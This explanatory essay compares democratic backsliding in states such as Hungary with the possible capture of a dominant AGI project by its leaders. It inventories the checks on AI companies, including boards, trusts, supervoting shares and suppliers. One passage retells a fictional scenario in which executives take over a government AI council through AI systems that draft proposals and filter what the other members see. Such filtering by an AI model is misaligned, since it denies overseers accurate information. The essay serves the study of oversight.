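# Differences between democratic backsliding in states and the capture of a dominant AGI project

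## What democratic backsliding is and what capturing an AGI project would mean

Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of democratic institutions by those who hold office. In its best-known form, an elected leader removes checks one by one, mostly by legal means, while elections continue. A check is a person, body or rule that can stop, reverse or expose leaders' decisions, such as a court that can strike down a law or a newspaper that can publish what a minister wants to hide.

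The same pattern might occur with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Whoever runs the first project to build it might get far ahead of everyone else, and might then escape the oversight meant to constrain them, much as some elected leaders have escaped theirs. Nobody has yet captured such a project, so the evidence from states applies only by analogy. How well the analogy holds depends on why backsliding works where it does.

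### Varieties of backsliding

*On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) defines backsliding as the state-led weakening or elimination of any of the political institutions that sustain an existing democracy. Because the term is so broad, the paper divides it into six varieties. Three had become rarer since the Cold War: coups d'état, in which soldiers or other state elites illegally oust the executive; blatant fraud on election day; and executive coups, in which a freely elected leader suspends the constitution in one sweep. There were five executive coups in the 1990s, and only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. Promissory coups, in which the plotters oust an elected government and promise to restore democracy soon, persisted. Strategic manipulation, which tilts an election long before polling day, was becoming more common, often together with executive aggrandizement.

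The relevant form of backsliding here is executive aggrandizement, in which an elected executive stays in office and weakens the checks on executive power one at a time, more slowly than any coup. Bermeo defines it by how the changes are made. Each one either goes to some sort of vote or is legally decreed by a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as the will of the people. In Turkey, for example, a 2010 referendum approved some two dozen constitutional changes, and the president gained the power to name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. In 2014 a new law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts.

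The comparison depends on which variety of backsliding is used. If the head of an AGI project dismissed the whole board overnight in breach of its charter, the closest match in Bermeo's list would be the executive coup, and a theory of slow erosion would be of little use.

Two further ideas describe how leaders use the law to do this. Corrales (2015), in *Autocratic Legalism in Venezuela*, coined "autocratic legalism" for the use, abuse and non-use of law to serve the executive. Under Hugo Chávez, the legislature four times passed laws that let the president rule by decree (use). Officials fined critical newspapers or denied them the foreign currency they needed to buy paper (abuse). They also let election rules go unenforced (non-use), and Corrales counted more than 45 types of irregularity across sixteen elections. In *Autocratic Legalism* (2018), the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele narrowed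 the phrase to focus on the making of new law, in which a leader with an electoral mandate uses constitutional and legal change to remove limits on power.

The other idea is constitutional hardball, which Tushnet (2004) describes in *Constitutional Hardball*. Politicians play hardball when they do something that standard legal doctrine permits, sometimes only barely, but that breaks a settled understanding of how politics is conducted. They do it because they think control of the whole government is at stake. Hardball overlaps with backsliding, but it can also strengthen a check on power. Tushnet's cases include the events around *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 decision that established the US Supreme Court's power to strike down laws.

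### Hungary, 2010 to 2020

In Hungary's 2010 election, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats in parliament. Parliament had a single chamber, which could amend the constitution with one two-thirds vote. An ordinary election had therefore given Orbán the power to change any law, including the rules for amending the constitution.

Hungary's parliament adopted a new constitution in 2011 with only the governing party's support. By January 2012, Halmai (2012) had warned in *Towards an illiberal democracy* that the text undermined the independence of the national bank, the constitutional court and the media, and let the government lock in its economic and social policy. Bánkuti, Halmai and Scheppele (2012) argued in *Disabling the Constitution* that the government had given itself the most freedom to act while entrenching its own appointees for the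 foreseeable future. (Entrenchment is a leader's growing protection against removal.) According to Scheppele, Orbán pushed opposition figures and neutral experts out of public bodies and then lengthened the terms of their successors.

The constitutional court resisted Orbán the longest, for about three years. He overcame it partly by adding judges, a year after Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had done the same in Turkey. At the same time, he gave the court the new job of hearing complaints from individuals. This would bring in more cases and require more judges, so critics could not tell whether he was packing the court or giving it the resources it needed. He also lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges. Because the most senior judges ran the courts, this opened up nearly half of the lower-court presidencies.

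The government also targeted the media regulator, the prosecutor's office and the election commission early on. Before the 2014 election, it redrew every electoral district and rewrote the election rules so that Fidesz could keep its two-thirds majority with a smaller share of the vote. Fidesz kept that majority in 2014 and 2018 (Filippov, *Hungary*, 2020).

Freedom House, a US-based organisation that grades countries on democracy, still rated Hungary a "consolidated democracy" in 2014. It rated the country "semi-consolidated" from 2015 to 2019 and moved it out of the group of democracies only in 2020, as a "hybrid regime", Insight Hungary reported in *Freedom House* (2020). In the same year V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2020* (2020), which is based on expert assessments, stated that Hungary was no longer a democracy, making it the European Union's first non-democratic member. C2DH's summary,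 *Varieties of Democracy (V-DEM) Report* (2020), gives the category as "electoral authoritarian regime", more commonly called "electoral autocracy".

Orbán finished most of the legal work in four years, but raters took ten to stop classifying Hungary as a democracy. Part of that delay is reasonable, since a captured court does its damage gradually. But anyone who waits for a formal rating before calling something erosion will probably wait a long time. Halmai (2018), in *The rise and fall of constitutionalism in Hungary*, stresses that neither the single-party state nor the police state had come back.

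### The template

Taken together, these accounts give a causal story in five claims.

1. The leader starts with a legitimate mandate.
2. There is a baseline of checks to erode.
3. Each step is legal and small.
4. Opponents fail to coordinate.
5. Elections continue and can still reverse the process.

None of the five is a law of nature, and some fit their own cases better than others.

The mandate gives leaders cover for everything that follows. In Ecuador 82 percent of voters endorsed Rafael Correa's plan for a constitutional assembly, which then sent the sitting congress into permanent recess. Bermeo writes that aggrandizement happens where a majority in favour of it is already forming.

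Democracies that backslide are usually weaker to begin with than they sound. Correa's three elected predecessors had all left office early, driven out by protests, hostile media and the decisions of legislators and judges. Scheppele thinks a healthy constitutional order is hard to bring down unless something has already weakened it. So erosion should be measured against the checks that actually worked at the start, and a constitution's text may be a poor guide to which ones did.

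"Legal and small" is the loosest claim of the five. A new constitution is not a small step, and Corrales's third category consists largely of officials ignoring the law. It is more accurate to say that leaders prefer steps that they can defend as legal and that look minor or technical one at a time. Bermeo's explanation is that donors now cut off aid after an illegal ouster, while clean elections bring prestige and money, so ambitious leaders turned from open seizures of power to small legal steps. If that is right, the claim depends on an outside penalty and should fail wherever nobody imposes one.

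Coordination fails for several reasons. Changes to districting or judicial appointments are too technical to draw mass protests, and the people who do understand them, mostly jurists and journalists, are easy to dismiss as a special interest. No single step is enough to trigger protest either. In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman (2021) reached a compatible result from sixteen cases. They found that polarization and the ruler's control of the legislature drive the process, and that its incremental character itself divides and disorients the opposition. Because all sixteen were cases of backsliding, they are good evidence of how the process unfolds once it has begun, but not of how often an attempt succeeds.

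The last claim has held up better in some countries than in others. At the end of 2015, Bermeo could cite Venezuela, where the opposition had just won a legislative supermajority, as a sign that voters could take back power. Less than three years later, Scheppele did not count Venezuela as a democracy at all. In Ecuador, by contrast, Correa accepted that his bid for a longer term had failed, and an election went ahead, though his protégé won it. Hungary's 2026 election tested the claim again, under rules written by Orbán's party. Elections can reverse backsliding as long as leaders who lose them still have to leave office.

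### What capture of an AGI project would be

A dominant AGI project is one whose AI is far ahead of everyone else's. It could take three forms. A company belongs to private owners and is subject to the law and force of its host state. A government-run project answers to officials, through a ministry, an agency or the military. In a consortium, several companies or states share control under an agreement. Real arrangements may well combine these forms.

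Capture means that one person or a small group gains control of the project without the checks meant to constrain them. A project can become dominant without being captured, for example if its board can still fire the chief executive. A sale is not capture if the new owner is bound by the same constraints as the old one. Nor is it capture if a founder has had unchecked control from the start, though that may be worse.

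*Extreme power concentration*, from 80,000 Hours, describes a fictional scenario in which capture happens without a dramatic vote. A company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. The US government, afraid of falling behind China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex takes three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analytics and AI advisers. By 2035, executives from Apex and another firm could seize the council outright, but they can leave it formally intact because their systems draft most of the proposals, evaluate the options and filter what the other members see. The scenario doesn't show how likely capture is, but it illustrates why counting board seats could miss it.

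Capturing a project is also different from using it to seize a state, and either can happen without the other. A chief executive might escape every internal check and still obey the tax authorities, and a head of state might use military AI to stage a coup while the project that built it remained properly governed. 80,000 Hours also points out that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, so controlling one could still fall far short of controlling everything. People who confuse the two may dismiss the capture of a company because it has no army, even though the danger would begin there, or treat a boardroom coup as the end of democracy, even though the host state still has its courts and police.

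### Testing the template claim by claim

For any given project, each of the five claims raises three questions. Which mechanism makes the claim true in states? What, if anything, serves the same function in the project? And do the project's leaders control it?

If the chief executive of an AGI company replaced three of the five members of its safety committee shortly before the release of a new model, it would look like court-packing.

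Packing a court matters in states because a constitutional court can nullify a law and the government has to comply. New judges change the majority but leave the court's name, building and procedures unchanged. Venezuela's government packed the courts in 2004, and according to a study that Corrales cites, none of the 45,474 rulings the Supreme Court issued from 2005 on went against the government. Judges are also hard to remove, which is a large part of why a leader with a two-thirds majority in parliament still needed three years to capture Hungary's court.

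The committee does roughly the job of a court if the company cannot release a model over the committee's objection. If the committee only advises, then someone else may do that job, such as a board that can dismiss the chief executive or a judge outside the company, or nobody may do it.

How serious it is to replace three committee members also depends on who controlled the committee under its rules on appointment, removal and override. If the chief executive always picked the members and could always dismiss them, the committee was never independent, and replacing three of them removes little protection, though it may reveal much about the chief executive's intentions. If outside trustees appointed the members and the chief executive had to get the bylaws rewritten to remove them, the replacement is as serious as packing a court, and possibly more so, because a committee without judicial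 tenure has no way to hold out for three years.

Research on democratic backsliding can help explain the capture of an AGI company even though the company holds no elections. Opponents can fail to coordinate without an electorate, as long as the steps toward capture are ambiguous and the people who might object have different things to lose. In a review of formal theories of backsliding, Grillo and colleagues sort the models by whether the constraint on the leader is vertical (voters) or horizontal (other institutions), and a project could have many horizontal constraints without any vertical ones. But where a project lacks something that states have, the parts of the theory that depend on it need to be re-examined. If leaders of states take small legal steps because voters and donors punish large illegal ones, then capture of a project without voters or donors may not proceed by small steps,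 unless someone else can impose the penalty.

The other mistake is to match institutions by name, treating a board as a parliament, a charter as a constitution and a safety committee as a court. Scheppele describes leaders who deliberately exploit this mistake. When accused of rigging a rule, they point to a respectable democracy that has the same one. The United States lets politicians draw district lines to their own advantage, but it requires districts of nearly equal size. Germany lets district sizes vary by up to 15 percent either side of the mean, but it allocates party-list seats so that the overall result matches the national vote. A government that copies the American line-drawing and the German size variation, but neither country's safeguard, can steal an election using rules found in respectable democracies. The head of an AGI project could likewise defend an advisory safety committee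 by naming a well-governed company that has one. A useful reply would be to ask what other safeguards that company has.

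## Establishing which checks existed: what private ownership changes

A company's other safeguards are harder to list than a country's. When Orbán packed Hungary's constitutional court, lawyers could say exactly what the court had been able to do, because they had a constitution and two decades of rulings to read. A private company may never have had an obligation to anyone outside it to maintain a check on its power.

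Checks can erode only if they existed to begin with. SpaceX, the rocket company that absorbed Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in 2026, had almost none, so an index of backsliding would show no decline there. Musk controlled roughly 85 percent of the votes before the company sold shares to the public that June. According to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*, it was already nearly impossible to fire him, and the sale would not change that.

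An auditor has to ask separately which checks can stop the leaders today and which ones the leaders have removed since a stated date. The democratic backsliding template helps only with the second question. If a project started with few checks, finding that none were removed does not show that its leaders are constrained.

Whether a check was removed can also depend on the date used as the baseline. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. In September it was preparing extra voting power for its founders, whose stakes would otherwise have given them only limited influence after the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. If the baseline is August, the founders gained power that other shareholders would otherwise have had, but if it is the morning of the listing, nothing changed,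 since everyone who bought a share could read the terms first. One defensible rule is to use the date when people last relied on the check, for instance because the company had cited it when hiring staff or reassuring a government. Shareholders' consent doesn't settle the matter either, because they can accept weak votes for themselves but not for everyone else the company's AI will affect.

### Listing checks by who can repeal them

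A useful inventory gives each check's source and then the people who could repeal it. The examples below are typical ones.

| Source | Example of a check | Who can repeal it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A law requiring directors to weigh a public purpose against profit | The legislature, though the company may be able to leave by changing its legal form or moving to another state |
| Charter | An outside trust's right to elect a majority of the directors | Whoever holds the votes that the charter requires for an amendment |
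| Contract | An investor's veto over a sale of the company | The parties together, or either of them once the term runs out |
| Policy | A published promise to test every model before release | Usually the executives or directors who adopted it |
| Custom | The chief executive never overrules the head of safety | Whoever stops keeping to it |

If the last column lists only the leaders, the check is just a promise, which they can break at the risk of embarrassment. The same body can appear in different rows at different companies. For example, abolishing a safety committee may require a shareholder vote if the charter established it, but if a board resolution created it, the board can dissolve it at the next meeting.

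Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, has the right to elect directors. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a close reading of the company's charter before the listing, points out that amending the charter to change the trust required both a stockholder vote above a set threshold and the agreement of at least 75 percent of the board. The trust was going to elect three of the five directors, so an amendment would have needed the agreement of four directors, including at least two chosen by the trust. That is strong protection, but the same reading warns that a separate document, the trust agreement, might offer another way to weaken the trust. Anyone auditing a check therefore needs every document that can change it, because leaders who want to remove the check will look for the easiest way to do so.

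After the listing, the trust elects four of seven directors, nearly the same proportion as before, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's registration statement that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust. If he is right, the group that can override this check has changed, even though the trust's share of board seats has hardly changed. Whether that weakens the trust depends on whom it is meant to restrain. It is probably safer than before from investors who want faster profits but less safe from the founders, who are the main concern in a theory of capture.

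Some checks also exempt a company from others. Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have an independent committee for nominating directors, but it exempts "controlled companies". According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic counts as one because the trust can elect most of its board, and it used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the committee. Nasdaq's rule never bound Anthropic, so the appointment removed no check that the listing rules had imposed, though to an outsider it might look like a leader's family taking over the body that picks the directors. It may still be a bad arrangement.

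### Whether a firm is enough like a state

Philosophers have long argued about how closely a firm resembles a state. Their debate provides a good list of differences between the two, though it can't quite settle whether the template applies.

The argument usually takes the form that *Firms, States, and Democracy* (González-Ricoy, 2014) calls the parallel-case argument. In its best-known version, the political scientist Robert Dahl held that if democracy is justified in the state, it must also be justified in economic enterprises. This works only if firms and states share certain features, those features are enough to justify democracy in a state, and no other difference between the two prevents the same conclusion for firms.

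Critics of the analogy between firms and states have proposed at least six differences: firms and states have different ends, shareholders own firms, workers consent to join them, workers can leave, workers may lack the expertise to run a business, and firms are more fragile than states. Defenders of the analogy reject all six, sometimes by arguing that the same objection would apply to the state. González-Ricoy replies that if only people who supply capital should govern a firm, then people who contribute nothing to the state's revenue should have no say in governing it. John Jay, the American founder, held roughly that view ("those who own the country ought to govern it"), but few people would now. Defenders also reply that if workers know too little to run a company, most citizens know too little to run a country, and that both can leave technical work to specialists, as democracies do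 with central banks. González-Ricoy treats voluntary membership, narrow goals and stiff competition as differences of degree. He concludes that the analogy gives a real reason for workplace democracy, but that other reasons can outweigh it.

*Little Republics* (González-Ricoy 2021) returns to the question through authority, which it defines empirically as the ability to issue commands that people generally follow. Some economists deny that firms contain any such authority. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz likened telling an employee to type a letter to telling a grocer to sell you a brand of tuna rather than a brand of bread. Ronald Coase, by contrast, argued that a worker moves from one department to another because somebody orders it.

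Assuming that managers have authority, it might still differ from an official's in several ways. A state may use physical force. People are born into a state and find it very hard to leave, whereas employees choose a job and can quit. State commands reach into most of life and affect basic interests more deeply. A state's authority is final, while a firm's is subordinate to the state's and, if the firm is a corporation, comes from the state. Restraining managers could also defeat the purpose of firms, which exist because giving orders can be more efficient than constantly renegotiating contracts. González-Ricoy thinks the analogy between firms and states holds despite all five objections. Some of the differences are too small to undermine it, others don't settle how authority should be regulated, and justice limits what efficiency can excuse.

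Other philosophers reject the analogy itself. They say that arguments of this form are inconclusive, that the analogy rests on a category mistake, and that it distracts from what democratizing a workplace would require.

The political theorist David Ciepley, whose account González-Ricoy draws on, traces both the English East India Company and today's constitutional republics back to the same model, the chartered town of the Middle Ages. Early corporations could pass regulations, judge and punish, and some could imprison people and wage war. On this view, the state charters corporations, so the owners' powers are partly a public grant, and the state could attach more conditions to that grant.

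Nearly all of this concerns whether firms *ought* to be democratic. The template is a prediction about how checks fail, so an objection can defeat one use of the analogy without defeating the other. Shareholders' property rights are the clearest example. If owners have a right to run their company, workers may have no claim to a vote, but the same right makes it easier for an owner to remove checks lawfully. Employees' freedom to quit weakens the case for giving them a vote, but it also lets them threaten their leaders in a way most citizens can't. Competition may excuse a firm from being democratic and can discipline its managers, but a dominant AGI project is by definition far ahead of its competitors.

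The category-mistake objection does little to weaken a prediction, which needs only the same mechanism at work in both places. The objection about inconclusiveness is stronger, because a company and a state may share four mechanisms and differ in the fifth. The point about final authority matters for both uses. A company's leaders can fill every committee inside it and still face judges they didn't appoint, though they can have some say in which judges they face.

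### What owners can lawfully change

A democracy can't ordinarily give one citizen ten votes, but a company can give ten votes to one share. Suppose a company has 100 shares. Its founder holds 15 of them, with ten votes each, and the other 85 carry one vote each. The founder then casts 150 of the 235 votes, or about 64 percent. More generally, someone who holds a fraction *s* of the shares at *k* votes each, while everyone else has one vote per share, controls this fraction of the votes:

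*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

The founder's share of the votes exceeds half when *s* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1), so at ten votes per share a founder needs just over 9 percent of the company. A two-thirds majority would take about 16.7 percent, so the founder with 15 percent would narrowly miss it. A charter clause requiring a two-thirds vote for amendments could therefore check this founder, but a simple-majority requirement would not.

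A founder can gradually lose this kind of control. If the company issued 65 new one-vote shares, the founder would hold 150 of 300 votes, exactly half. Founders' special shares also commonly turn into ordinary ones when sold. In that case, selling six of the 15 would leave the founder with 90 of 181 votes, just under half.

SpaceX uses the ten-to-one design. Its Class A shares, which it sold to the public, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. Musk holds around 94 percent of Class B. Under this design, a shareholder needs at least about 36 percent of all shares to reach 85 percent of the votes, so Musk's control comes from a very large holding as well as from the extra votes per share.

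At Anthropic, by contrast, the seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and the Class A shares on sale to the public carry the other 49.9 percent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the co-founders decides how to vote the Class F share, so four of them can control it while all seven remain.

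The founders also owned about 1.7 billion ordinary shares between them in late September. That is roughly 13 percent of the company at the offering price of $83, which values the outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion. Under the ten-vote design, they would lose their majority if their stake fell below about 9 percent. Under Anthropic's design, they would keep it even if they sold their entire stake, because their voting power doesn't depend on their economic stake and new shares don't dilute it. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports these terms from the prospectus.

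If fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company redeems the founders' Class F share without payment, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A majority of shareholder votes doesn't give the founders a majority of the board, because their share decides the election of only the three directors whom the trust doesn't elect.

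Supervoting shares are common among technology companies. Mark Zuckerberg has them at Meta, and Google gave them to its founders before it went public. OpenAI is harder to classify. It filed its draft registration statement confidentially in June 2026, which kept its share structure from the public, according to The Tech Portal's *OpenAI confidentially files for IPO through draft S-1 submission to US SEC* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reported that, as of November, OpenAI did not plan to list until the following year. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, also has some control over the company. At all of these companies, voting percentages are good evidence of who would win a shareholder vote but much weaker evidence of who makes the day-to-day decisions about whether to train or release a model.

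Owners can also change which law governs the company by reincorporating, which means moving its legal home to another state. Hungary's government didn't have that option and had to rewrite the country's constitution. Tesla, the carmaker Musk runs, had only one class of shares. An investor who owned nine of them sued and won the cancellation of Musk's 2018 pay package, though an appeal restored it in late 2025. Tesla also reincorporated in Texas and adopted rules that limited lawsuits to major shareholders.

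SpaceX was already a Texas corporation when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Texas law lets a corporation block suits by shareholders who together hold less than 3 percent of its stock. At the offer price, which valued SpaceX at about $1.77 trillion, 3 percent was worth about $53 billion. SpaceX also requires investors to take disputes to arbitration and bars class actions. On a 2025 earnings call, Musk said he wanted enough control at Tesla to steer it, but not so much that nobody could remove him if he went crazy. He has control of SpaceX, and it is hard to see who could remove him.

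Reincorporation is legal, like the steps the template describes, but it is not a small step, because one decision can change a whole set of checks at once. The move is easy to detect, since it has a date and a public record. It is harder to recognise that a check has been lost when the company presents the move as a matter of costs or convenience.

Restructuring can make a company's checks harder to track. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) included xAI among the developers whose corporate structures reflected concerns about AI safety. Musk then combined xAI with SpaceX (CNA, *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*). Anyone who had listed xAI's checks in 2025 would have had to work out which were still binding. A check on a subsidiary may formally survive a merger but lose its value because the parent company now makes the important decisions.

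Finally, owners can sell. In an ordinary company, the possibility of a sale is a check because a buyer can acquire a badly run business and replace its managers. States have no close equivalent except conquest. Supervoting shares weaken this check by letting the founders refuse a buyer. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its structure could make an unwanted merger or the removal of directors more difficult. But the same protection would also keep out a buyer who wanted to remove the company's safeguards.

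### Investors and suppliers as checks

Ownership also divides power, particularly in young companies that need outside money. Venture capital firms usually ask for board seats and preferred shares, which often come with a veto over certain major corporate actions. Fan and Nguyen describe how investors who control the board can influence the hiring and firing of senior managers, the budget and a sale of the company. If the company later has to raise money at a lower valuation, new investors may demand a new board of their own. This process can leave founders with little of the company. At the startup NetScaler, the venture firm Sequoia ended up with 60 percent and the founder with 3 percent.

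Investors may hold control rights, which are legal powers to appoint, dismiss, veto or sell, and are separate from a share of the profits. An investor whose signature a leader needs can block decisions, much as a second chamber of parliament can. But investors bargain for vetoes to protect their money, and they may use their influence against the people overseeing the leaders. After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, pressure from investors and employees reportedly made the board want him back within a day. He returned in less than a week, with a new board. An inventory of checks should therefore record both what an investor can veto and what the investor stands to gain.

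Vetoes of this kind often disappear when a company goes public, because preferred shares usually convert to ordinary ones. The conversion is routine and everyone involved may welcome it, so few people would call it erosion. A large financial stake can also come without votes. Amazon and Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, but thezvi notes that they receive Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them. If such an investor sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally regain their votes. Even then, the public shareholders together can't outvote the founders.

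Suppliers may have more practical power than shareholders. Training and running advanced AI takes enormous computing capacity, and a developer that loses its chips or cloud contracts has to slow down, regardless of its charter. By the time it listed, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. It had also agreed to pay SpaceX, a direct competitor, $1.25 billion a month for three years, or $45 billion in all, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*. Anthropic also sells through cloud companies. Amazon's and Google's platforms brought in 47 percent of its revenue in 2025, as the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* relays from Reuters.

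On its own, this dependence isn't a check. The reported contracts mostly bind the buyer. Anthropic owes $111 billion to Google's cloud business and $110 billion to Amazon's whether or not it uses the capacity. Its leaders therefore need to keep revenue growing, but the contracts don't give anyone the power to stop a takeover from inside. Suppliers also have reasons not to intervene. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering, so cutting off the company would hurt their investments as well as their sales. A developer that buys from many suppliers can also survive losing one more easily.

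Suppliers could act as a check on a developer's leaders, as foreign donors do in Bermeo's account, but only if they were willing to lose business by withdrawing what the leaders need. In a cloud company's or chipmaker's contract, the relevant clause is the one that sets out when the supplier may stop service. Non-payment is an obvious ground, but a right to stop service because the leaders had dismissed their overseers would be a much stronger check.

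## Finding who can remove the leaders when there is no electorate

A supplier can slow a project by cutting off its computing, but it cannot dismiss the project's leaders. Voters in a democracy can remove their leaders, but an AGI company has no electorate, so either someone else holds that power or no one does. How much protection is lost without voters depends partly on how well they use that power, and their record is mixed.

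### How reliably voters remove leaders

Elections deter a leader from removing checks only if enough of the leader's own supporters would switch sides over it. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, tested whether Americans would. In August and September 2018 they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,691 people to choose between two invented candidates for a state legislature, sixteen times. They varied the candidates' age, race, profession, party and policies at random. In seven of the pairs, one candidate took an undemocratic position, for example that a governor of the candidate's own party should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges whom the other party had appointed. Because they assigned this position at random, any fall in that candidate's support measures how much voters minded it.

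The undemocratic candidate's share of the vote fell from 50 percent to 38.3 percent, enough to lose almost any election. But randomly pairing parties with policies produces candidates who rarely exist in real life. When Graham and Svolik looked only at realistic combinations, the penalty shrank to 3.5 percentage points. Party loyalty explains much of this. In contests between the parties, 63.1 percent of respondents backed their own party's candidate when neither candidate was undemocratic. That fell to 54.8 percent when their own candidate was undemocratic, a loss of only about 13 percent of the candidate's supporters. Executive aggrandizement was among the offences that voters punished least, and they punished extramarital affairs and unpaid taxes more than violations of democratic principles.

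These were hypothetical votes about minor offices, so they might understate how much people would do if a real leader threatened their rights. But a real election gave a similar result. In Montana in 2017, most people had voted by post when a candidate for Congress assaulted a journalist on the eve of the election. Graham and Svolik compared postal votes with election-day votes and found that voters crossed party lines to punish him only in moderate precincts. In *Study finds Americans prize party loyalty over democratic principles* (2020), a Yale University article, Svolik said that the results made it unsurprising that voters had failed to stop aspiring autocrats in Turkey, Hungary and Venezuela.

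Voters have also removed governments less often than people in stable democracies might expect. Przeworski's *Why Bother With Elections?* (2018) counts about 3,000 national elections since 1788, and incumbents lost roughly one in five. Between 1788 and 2008, power changed hands through 544 elections and 577 coups. Many of the 3,000 elections were never competitive, so the one-in-five rate is too low for a healthy democracy. *Electoral Turnovers*, by Marx, Pons and Rollet, covers some 2,500 national elections since 1945. The ruling party has lost an average of about 40 percent of these in recent years, according to Reason's *Voting Out Incumbents Boosts Economic Growth, Decreases Corruption*.

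In *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states*, Przeworski (2014) found that a country took nine elections on average to reach its first change of party in power, 3.4 more to reach the second and 2.3 more to reach the third. He argues that this is because a leader who gives up power has to trust the winners not to destroy him, which is much easier once somebody has already lost office and survived. Something similar may apply to the founder of a company. A chief executive who expects to leave rich and respected has less reason to resist removal than one who expects lawsuits or prosecution.

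On 12 April 2026, sixteen years after Viktor Orbán returned to power, Hungarians voted out his party, Fidesz, which they had re-elected in 2014, 2018 and 2022. Turnout was 79.56 percent, according to *Hungary’s parliamentary elections*, the Council of Europe parliamentary assembly's account of its observers' report. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats, and Fidesz fell from 135 to 52. Orbán conceded that night. OSCE/ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) describes a free campaign and a genuine choice, but an unequal contest because the ruling party had advantages that blurred the line between party and state.

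Tisza won 71 percent of the seats with about 55 percent of the constituency vote. The electoral rules magnify the largest party's lead. They had helped Orbán in 2010, and his government had reworked them to its own advantage, but this time they helped his opponent. With two-thirds of parliament, Magyar could amend the constitution and replace officials whom Orbán had appointed. Without that majority, the Constitutional Court could have blocked his reforms, Bluewin's *Magyar's party wins two-thirds majority* (2026) reported on election night. A hundred days later, his government was reshaping the presidency, the courts and the media, sometimes controversially, according to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a fact sheet from the pro-democracy group D-Hub. The fact sheet also raises the question of whether Tisza will reform the rules that now favor it.

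So late reversal is possible, at least once, and Svolik's list of failures has become shorter. But the result doesn't refute the experiment, because many Hungarians may have restored their country's checks while voting about prices and hospitals. According to the D-Hub sheet, Magyar kept his campaign on everyday economic concerns. An underrated advantage of an electorate is that it can remove a leader who has captured everything else even if few voters care about courts, because they will eventually be angry about something. A company's substitutes for an electorate also tend to act when results are bad, but a dominant AGI project is by definition getting very good results.

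### Who could do the voters' job in a company

Nobody in a company has the same combination of traits as voters. A leader can redraw voters' districts but can't choose who the voters are. Most voters know little about how government works from inside, and a secret ballot lets them act against the leader at almost no risk to themselves.

Shareholders are the closest in form to an electorate. Nobody appoints them, though a company that sells its shares privately can choose its buyers. They rely on what the company discloses, which may include little about its most advanced systems. Voting takes almost no effort, but unequal share classes can leave their votes without effect. Even where votes count equally, a small shareholder has little reason to feel responsible for the outcome. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, recounts an argument by the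 economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about a bidder who offers to raise a company's profits by making it "dirty". Shareholders who would prefer a clean company may still sell to this bidder, because each thinks their own small holding won't decide the outcome.

Directors usually have the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and a handful of them can do it in one meeting. Shareholders, a trust or the existing board chooses the directors, depending on the company's charter. Directors can ask for any document, but they meet only now and then, and the executives prepare most of what they read. If they dismiss a successful chief executive, they may lose their seats, their standing in the industry and possibly the company itself.

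A trust or foundation is one step further from the company's leaders than the board is. Its trustees typically choose their own successors and may have no money at stake. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call such people "agents without principals". A leader can't easily bribe trustees who hold no shares, but only the other trustees can replace one who is lazy, mistaken or too friendly with management. Trustees also know less than directors unless the company has agreed to inform them.

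Employees know the most about the company, but the executives hire them and can fire them, and an employee who objects may lose shares worth more than a lifetime's salary. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls people in this position "superstakeholders" because their stake in future profits gives them a reason to side with whoever promises growth. Even so, employees acting together can stop a company as long as AI systems can't replace them.

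People decide for themselves to become customers, and they can leave without anyone's permission. But most know only the product. A business that has built systems around one model has to pay to switch, and if the project is dominant, the alternatives are worse. So customers are most useful as a check before a project becomes dominant.

### How a board weakens by agreement

*Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) offers a theory of how directors lose their independence that doesn't involve voters. In this theory, nobody knows exactly how able a chief executive is, so the board revises its estimate as it sees the company's results. It may hire someone else if the results are bad. Good results make the chief executive hard to replace, and so able to bargain with the directors over pay and over who fills empty seats on the board.

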